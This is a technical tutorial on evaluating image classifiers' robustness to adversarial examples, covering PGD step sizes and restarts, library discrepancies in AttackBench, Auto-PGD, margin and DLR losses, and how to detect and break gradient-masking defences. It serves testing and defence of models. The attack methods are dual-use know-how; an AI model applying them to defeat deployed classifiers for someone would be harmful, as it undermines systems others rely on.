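Setting the budget, step size, number of steps, restarts and loss explicitly is safer than relying on a library's defaults, but even matching settings don't guarantee the same results from two libraries. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* ran three versions of PGD on five CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 0.1 and five steps of 0.02. SecML-Torch's own version and AdvLib's succeeded on all five images, while Foolbox's succeeded on four. When the goal was to have the images classified as "dog", with a budget of 0.2 and ten steps, the first two again succeeded on all five and Foolbox's on one. The tutorial doesn't explain the difference, and five images are too few to rank the libraries.

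### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues studied such differences on a much larger scale in AttackBench, which compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran the attacks against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some undefended and some trained or designed to resist attacks.

AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which allows about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. It enforces the limit by wrapping the model. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack stops making progress. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example the attack found.

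AttackBench measures the smallest change that causes an error on each image. PGD needs a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark runs it at ten budgets, doubling or halving at first and then narrowing the range. These runs share the 2,000 passes. The results give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve.

To judge how good an attack is, AttackBench builds a reference curve from the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. Let $\rho$ be clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. The attack's optimality is:

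$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

If clean accuracy is 0.9 and the reference curve reaches zero at a budget of 10 pixel levels, $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9. With areas of 4.2 for the attack and 3 for the reference, the optimality is $4.8/6$, or 80%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every image, though smaller changes may still exist.

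The table gives the L∞ scores on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The averages cover all five models, including two that the table leaves out.

| Attack and library | Undefended model | Model that obscures gradients | Adversarially trained model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4 | 76.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 88.6 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 89.4 |
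| PGD, DeepRobust | 86.0 | 81.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 |
| PGD, ART | 77.4 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 88.2 |
| FGSM, five libraries | 56.2 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 |

On each of these models, the five libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested with FGSM all got the same score as one another, as expected from such a simple method. The PGD scores differ by almost 20 points on the undefended model, but by only 3.3 on the adversarially trained one, where the libraries' ranking is nearly reversed. No library's PGD scored best on every model.

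Much of the gap probably comes from default settings. AttackBench used each library's defaults, and Torchattacks moves each pixel by 2/255 per step regardless of the budget. At a budget of 1/255 or less, that step moves every pixel to the edge of its permitted range, wherever it started, so PGD never tests the points in between. Budgets this small matter most for fragile models. An owner who tests at 8/255 with a suitable step size may see a much smaller difference.

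The most dramatic result in the published version of Cinà and colleagues' paper has a similar explanation. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and ART's version scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default and the original used one, and the extra starts used up the permitted passes before the search had tried smaller budgets. At a single fixed budget with no limit on passes, five starts would normally help.

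AttackBench also found outright failures. When Torchattacks' Auto-PGD attacked the undefended CIFAR-10 model in batches, it made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images that such a model gets wrong without any attack. An owner who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that an undefended network was almost perfectly robust. The same code was among the best when it attacked one image at a time. Other implementations crashed, including Torchattacks' DeepFool attack, which could fail on a batch because of an indexing error.

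AdvLib's good results warrant some caution because two of AttackBench's authors, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, wrote that library. However, the benchmark's code is public, and its counts of forward and backward passes leave little doubt about the Auto-PGD failure. A tester can count passes the same way by adding a counter to the model's `forward` function.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the benchmark by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. A practical way is to run two implementations on the same few hundred images and compare the results image by image. If only one fools the classifier on an image, the tester can verify the success by checking that the saved file is within the perturbation budget and valid pixel range, then classifying it again. Every verified success counts against the model, even if only one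 implementation found it.

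## Choosing the steps, step size, restarts and loss

A correct PGD implementation can still produce a weak attack if the number of steps, step size, number of restarts or loss is poorly chosen, which can make the model look more robust than it is. The table gives starting values for an L∞ attack and a test for each.

| Setting | Starting value | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | run 200 and see whether robust accuracy falls |
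| Step size | ε/4 | try ε/10, ε and 2ε |
| Restarts | 10 | plot robust accuracy after each restart |
| Loss | cross-entropy and a margin loss, in separate runs | compare the successes image by image |

The tester can keep every success from the tuning runs and add it to the final result.

### Steps and step size

One step moves each input value by $\alpha$, so $T$ steps move it by at most $\alpha T$. An attack that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the $\varepsilon$-ball only if $\alpha T \ge \varepsilon$. After a random start, a value may have to move from one edge of the ball to the other, a distance of $2\varepsilon$.

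When Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network, they used 7 steps of 2 pixel levels against a budget of 8. The steps add up to 14 levels. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge after four steps and has three left for changes of direction, but one that starts at −8 and has to rise only gets to +6. If the starting points are uniformly random, and leaving clipping aside, the share of values that can reach the edge they need is:

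$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha T}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

For 7 steps of 2, this is 14/16, or 87.5%. If the tester instead sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, it is only 50%.

Steps that are too short can make PGD weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran ten-step PGD on a classifier of network traffic and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. Average accuracy was 71.3% under FGSM. Under PGD it was 76.1% with steps of 0.01, 72.4% with steps of 0.02 and 67.9% with steps of 0.05. A simple explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses all of it. PGD beat FGSM only with steps of 0.05, which add up to more than the largest budget. The paper instead attributes the result to projection, which it says keeps the attack away from the edge at small budgets, but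 projection puts a value that overshoots exactly on the edge. The paper recommends a step size of $\varepsilon/T$, which is just enough to reach the edge from the original input and leaves no room for a change of direction.

Steps that are too long overshoot, so most testers choose an intermediate size. Croce and Hein tried $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ on 43 models, and $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum gave the lowest robust accuracy most often. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from a random start, enough to cross the ball two and a half times. It runs the attack once per image because it studies the path the attack takes, but an owner measuring robust accuracy should add restarts.

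### What extra steps and restarts achieve

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results show how much the settings can matter. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two networks adversarially trained with PGD.

| Attack | Runs | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 1 | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1 | – | 45.8 |
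| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8 | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3 | – |

On CIFAR-10, going from one step to 20 lowered the measured accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 because other settings made no significant difference.

On MNIST, each step was 0.01, so 40 steps cover 0.4 of the 0.6 between opposite edges. By the formula above, a third of the values could not reach the edge they needed, which may partly explain why 100 steps did better. Compared with a single 40-step run, the 100-step run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and used 60 extra gradients per surviving image. Twenty 40-step runs lowered it by 2.8 points but needed 760 extra gradients. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the run until the results stop changing, then use the remaining computation for restarts.

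Restarts help less on some models. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD from a new random point whenever it began to repeat itself, with a limit of 500 steps per image. On four CIFAR networks, PGD took an average of 35 to 44 steps to begin repeating on the images that survived, so the limit allowed about a dozen restarts. The restarts lowered robust accuracy by only 0.25 to 0.34 points compared with a single run.

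### Checking for convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps for at least a few inputs. The curve should level off, and doubling the number of steps should not produce more successes. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They also note that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

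Plotting the loss for a single image helps find out what is wrong. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the run is too short. If it keeps jumping up and down, the step size is too large. If it rises steadily but the model still classifies the image correctly, a different loss may work better. A loss that never moves usually means the gradient is zero or useless, which can have several causes besides the settings.

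Step size and restarts need their own checks. For step size, the tester can repeat the attack with steps several times larger and smaller. If either change noticeably lowers robust accuracy, the search should continue in that direction. For restarts, the tester can run the attack at least once with ten or more random starts, which Carlini and colleagues say has been effective.

An attack can pass these checks without having found the highest loss. In the fixed-step runs that Croce and Hein compared with Auto-PGD, the loss tended to level off too low. The runs used 1,000 steps, and doubling that number would have changed little, so a tester could easily have concluded that the attack had converged. One reason the loss levels off too low is the cycling that Doldo and colleagues observed.

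### Auto-PGD

A fixed step size has to work both for crossing the ball and for settling on a maximum. Long steps explore quickly but keep overshooting the highest point, while short steps tend to climb the nearest maximum. Fixed-step PGD also takes the same first 100 steps whether it runs for 100 steps or 1,000. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with long steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps.

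1. Take a first step of size $2\varepsilon$ and project the result. Under L∞, this puts every value with a nonzero gradient on the edge of the permitted range.
2. Give each later step some momentum, by combining 75% of the ordinary PGD move with 25% of the previous move.
3. Store the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
5. After halving it, go back to the stored point and continue from there.

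If $\eta$ is the current step size and $g^k$ the gradient at $x^k$, line 2 is:

$$z = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\text{sign}(g^k)\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

Suppose the step size is 4 levels and a pixel's change has just gone from +1 to +3. The pixel next moves up by 3.5 levels if the gradient still points up, but down by only 2.5 if the gradient has reversed, so momentum reduces the back-and-forth movement.

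The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

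The first condition is met at step 22 unless the loss has risen at least 17 times. The second condition catches some cycles that the first would miss, such as three small rises followed by one large fall.

The earlier two-input example shows why halving the step size helps. Steps of 0.4 kept PGD alternating between $a = 0.4$ and $a = 0.8$, on either side of the minimum at $a = 0.5$. If PGD goes back to 0.4 and halves the step to 0.2, it moves to 0.6, where the margin is the same as at 0.4. If it goes back to 0.4 again and halves the step to 0.1, it reaches the minimum.

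Auto-PGD also sets its checkpoints according to the total number of steps. A 1,000-step run reaches its first checkpoint only at step 220, so the loss rises more slowly at first than in a 100-step run, but it ends higher.

A simpler rule may do about as well. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps with the same momentum and let the step size fall smoothly from $2\varepsilon$ to zero:

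$$\alpha_i = \varepsilon\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi i}{100}\right)$$

Seven of the CIFAR-10 networks they attacked under an L∞ budget also appear in Croce and Hein's tests. With cross-entropy, this schedule left robust accuracy lower than a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD did on all seven, by 0.07 to 0.16 points on six and by 0.55 points on the other. The two papers' set-ups may differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that shrinking the steps matters more than exactly when they shrink.

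Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD improves on fixed-step PGD. In their tests on one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD. However, Croce and Hein's own Auto-PGD run left 61.74% on a network with the same source and clean accuracy, using 100 steps where Doldo and colleagues allowed 500. More steps should not make an attack nearly 8 points weaker, so the result more likely reflects a fault in the set-up. Three other networks show even larger gaps, of about 11 points each. On the remaining three, the two attacks were within about 1.2 points.

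Researchers have also tried giving each pixel its own step size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets it from the pixel's past gradients and presents the method as an extension of PGD with guaranteed convergence. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the highest loss, because a deep network's loss surface is uneven.

### Why cross-entropy can fail

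The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term in the gradient is close to zero. An L∞ attack uses only the gradient's signs, so small values are harmless unless they round to zero. In the usual 32-bit format, $p_y - 1$ rounds to zero when the correct logit leads the others by more than about 17, which removes the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit. When the lead exceeds about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

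Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images for each divisor. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the predicted class for any image, but it made the attack far more effective. An owner can try this by adding one division to the model's wrapper.

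### Margin and DLR losses

Another solution is to use a loss without exponentials. The margin loss, which researchers usually call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, compares the correct logit with the highest wrong one:

$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

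$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. The division also favours points where the top two classes are close together and well ahead of the third, so the predicted class is about to change. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a detector that only distinguishes malicious from benign.

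Suppose a four-class model gives logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The table compares the three losses before and after multiplying the logits by 100.

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 500, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | about $10^{-87}$, stored as 0 |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both sets of logits give the same predicted class, but cross-entropy has no usable gradient for the second. The CW gradient is 100 times larger for the second set but has the same signs, so an L∞ attack takes the same steps for both. The DLR gradient with respect to the input doesn't change.

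Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack when precision is not an issue, because a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255. The first version failed to fool the model, which gave the correct class a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, and its loss was 1.196. The second succeeded, with 57.45% for a wrong class and 34.74% for the correct one, but its loss was lower, at 1.057. The other two losses, calculated from the published logits, are higher for the successful version. CW is −0.40 for the first version and 0.50 for the second, and DLR is −0.36 and 0.13.

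### Loss or step rule?

Croce and Hein tested every combination on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, with 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows results for PGD with momentum and steps of $\varepsilon/4$, the best fixed setting.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
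| CW | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 4.4 points with fixed steps and 5.5 points with Auto-PGD. Switching from fixed steps to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 with DLR. An owner with time for only one improvement should therefore try another loss.

These averages partly reflect a few extreme cases. On one of the 43 models, Auto-PGD left an accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR, which alone shifts the average by about two points. Many adversarially trained networks show a smaller difference. The gains in the table are also specific to L∞, since Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between losses under L2.

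Auto-PGD did better than all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were defences that distort the gradient, where fixed steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that such long steps amount to a partly informed random search.

Cross-entropy is still worth running. It beat both CW and DLR by 0.09 to 0.80 points on all five MNIST networks that Yu and colleagues tested. It also beat CW on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with CW. For a single run, DLR is a safer choice than CW, because CW was up to 21 points worse on Croce and Hein's models and never more than 5 points better.

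### Newer losses

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step. An earlier version of their method, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap between the top two, so the gap is always 1. The 2025 version calculates the scale that should minimize rounding errors. The table gives some of their results for 100-step attacks, in per cent. The last column is for AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps.

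| Network | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, defence from the logit-scaling experiment | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images | 61.60 | 60.47 | 60.67 | 59.70 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, trained to enlarge its margins | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

In the first two rows, one rescaled attack comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation. The calculated scale adds little, since the older MIFPE was never more than 0.2 points behind it on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget.

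Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That explanation fits the first row, but rescaling has another effect that may matter more on less confident networks. In the failed attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the runner-up class holds 29% of the probability assigned to wrong classes. Rescaling the logits so that the top two differ by 1 raises its share to 63%. The gradient then concentrates on the class most likely to overtake the correct one, much as it does with the CW loss.

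Liu and colleagues address the same weakness in stages. Their attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then switches to a loss that pushes down competing wrong classes one after another so that the strongest wrong class can rise. They report better results than earlier gradient attacks with less computation.

An older method tries to improve the attack's first few steps, which may move towards a class the attack cannot reach within the budget. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) adds a loss term that rewards any large change in the output probabilities, then gradually reduces its weight to zero. The term smooths the loss surface early on without changing the final goal. But the attack computes its margin from probabilities instead of logits, so it can fail on very confident models in the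 same way as cross-entropy. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it left 79.69% accuracy on the defence from the logit-scaling experiment.

None of the 100-step attacks in the table came close to AutoAttack on the network in the last row. Croce and Hein's results for another network with the same kind of training suggest that those attacks needed to target specific wrong classes. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 50.26% when it aimed for any wrong class, and to 41.74% when it aimed for each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases across their CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, but usually weaker on MNIST. With ten classes, trying every target takes nine runs, about as much computation as ten restarts. With 1,000 classes, the tester can limit the attack to the nine wrong classes that the model ranks highest on the original image, as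 Croce and Hein did.

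## When the attack fails but the model is still vulnerable

A common reason PGD misses an adversarial example is gradient masking, where the model's gradients give the attack too little signal or send it in the wrong direction. Masking can make PGD fail without moving the decision boundary further from the image, as true robustness would.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

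### Three forms of masking and their remedies

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero, but a larger change can still alter the model's answer.

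The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns almost the same image it received, as JPEG compression does, the attack can pretend that $g$ changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

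The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% under the attack used by the defence's creators and 0% under BPDA. A version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The creators had trained that version against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

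Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each input. One ImageNet defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random. An attack that computes the gradient for a single random choice may find a change that works only for that choice. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many choices $t_1, \dots, t_n$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

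Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the correct sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws is correct about 98% of the time. The resizing defence kept 32.8% accuracy when its creators attacked it with a small fixed set of patterns, and they dismissed an attack on the full range as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model was wrong all ten times.

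Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a computation many times before classifying the input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions together. If each of 100 repetitions scales the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each scales it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

The remedy is to find a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the repeated computation $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attack then searches over $z$ and can skip $g$ when it computes gradients. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest picture that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect search would have left these unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and altered them, so they used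 BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

The table shows the accuracy that remained on all nine defences. The datasets and budgets differ, so the figures do not rank them.

| Defence | Dataset | Form of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
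| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

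Both defences without masking train on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either.

Masking can also occur in a model with no obviously problematic component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models. Talluri's literature review in *AUTO-ART* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

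### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. In each case, an attack does no better, or does worse, than one with less information or freedom. An attacker with more information or freedom could always have used the more limited attack, so the result points to a flaw in the attack they chose.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds more often than PGD | PGD gets stuck, or its step size is wrong | plot the loss at each step, then try smaller steps and more restarts |
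| A black-box attack beats PGD | the gradients are zero or misleading | study the images that only the black-box attack fools, then try BPDA or another loss |
| PGD with an unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | the gradient vanishes, or the loss is flat | print the gradient's size, then change the loss |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed | the loss is jagged, or the model's answers vary | classify the same input repeatedly, then average the gradients |
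| A larger budget does not lower accuracy under PGD | PGD stops at the same obstacle each time | plot accuracy against budget until it should reach zero |

The second symptom appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples built on a different model.

An unlimited budget allows the attacker to replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a version of PGD with momentum still left one network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, and attributes this to gradient masking. Even a budget of half the pixel range can turn every image grey, which limits a ten-class model to about 10%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a CIFAR-10 defence that kept nearly 40% at that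 budget. The paper proposing the defence had cited its falling accuracy curve as evidence against masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further. The code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary functions and using a margin loss reduced accuracy at 8/255 from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class, with five restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

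Random sampling should almost never beat a working gradient attack, because most random changes have little effect. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples per image, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images. In another case from *On Adaptive Attacks*, a few thousand random changes per image were enough to bring an MNIST defence's accuracy below 50%. The cause was randomness inside the model, which misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

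Black-box tests can miss gradient masking in randomised models, because random outputs interfere with gradient-free attacks too. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the model's random choices and attacking that version first. If the attack still fails, something besides randomness is stopping it.

### What passing results look like

In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran all five checks on a CIFAR-10 defence. The defence adds a second network that estimates how an attack has changed the classifier's answer and tries to correct it. The attacks used a budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another.

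| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82.72% |
| PGD, 1 step | 76.81% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 44.83% |
| PGD examples built on another network | 70.13% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget 16/255 | 26.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget 32/255 | 14.66% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget 64/255 | 8.12% |
| PGD, 40 steps, effectively unlimited budget | 0% |

Accuracy fell with more steps and fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, and white-box access made the attack more effective. For the images on which PGD failed, 100,000 random samples per image also found no adversarial example.

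The one-step comparison may have been too easy to pass. The 40-step attack moved each pixel by 0.007 per step, or about 1.8 levels out of 255. If the one-step attack used the same step size, it used less than a quarter of the budget, and FGSM would have been a better comparison.

In another of Zhou and colleagues' results, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reduced an ordinary adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy but left the new defence at 43.17%. DDN, a different L2 attack, reduced the new defence to 10.63%, so Carlini and Wagner's attack had missed many adversarial examples. The defence's advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 2.45 percentage points under PGD but only 0.42 under AutoAttack.

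### Networks that resist only FGSM

A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. FGSM training lowers the loss at one point, the end of a single full-budget step. The network can do this by becoming more robust, or by making the loss rise near the original image and fall again before the step ends. In the second case, FGSM steps past the high-loss points in between, while PGD can find them because it takes smaller steps.

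Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with FGSM, a 25-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| FGSM at 8/255, normal run | 67.0 | 33.5 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
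| FGSM at 8/255, collapsed run | 78.0 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class, 16/255 | 70.5 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The two runs at 8/255 used the same method and budget, but one became almost as robust as the PGD-trained network and the other lost all its robustness. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting, a term Gomes takes from 2020 work by Wong and colleagues. Pan later tracked the same kind of failure, and in both cases clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM do not reveal it.

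The network trained with FGSM at 16/255 was more accurate on attacked images (88.5%) than on clean ones (71.0%). This is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues observed. Masking can also occur without label leaking. The last network in the table was trained on adversarial examples generated without using the correct label, and its accuracy under FGSM stayed below its clean accuracy, but PGD still reduced its accuracy to 3%.

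Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In the masked networks, the loss rose sharply near the image and then quickly fell. Anyone training with a single-step attack can catch the collapse by running PGD on a few hundred held-out images after each epoch.

### An adaptive attack from start to finish

An adaptive attack is designed to exploit how a particular defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks* examines thirteen defences published at leading conferences and reports attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The creators of nearly all these defences had already tested them against attacks they considered adaptive, but they had often reused an attack designed for another defence.

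One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a layer produces 3.00, 2.00 and 1.99. The defence passes on 3.00, 2.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the last value to 2.01, the defence passes on 3.00, 0 and 2.01 instead. The next layer then receives a very different input, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump.

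The defense's original evaluation reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 50.0% with adversarial training. Researchers who reviewed it noticed several weaknesses before running anything. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts. The black-box tests relied on examples transferred from another model, which often fail even when the target is vulnerable. Some attacks designed for L2 also did almost as well as the L∞ attacks, although they should have done much worse under an L∞ budget.

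The researchers started with ordinary PGD and raised the number of steps to 400. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit as the input moved in a random direction. Even changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range made the gap jump from one nearly flat section to another. The gradient measured only the slope within a tiny section, not the jumps at its edges.

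They concluded that the attack should measure how the loss changes over a wider area. A simple example shows why this works. Suppose the loss is $x$ rounded to one decimal place. At $x = 0.52$, its gradient is zero. But the loss is 0.7 at $x = 0.72$ and 0.3 at $x = 0.32$, so the average slope between them is $(0.7 - 0.3)/0.4 = 1$. For an image, a standard way to estimate this slope is to add and subtract random changes $\delta_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

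$$\hat g = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j$$

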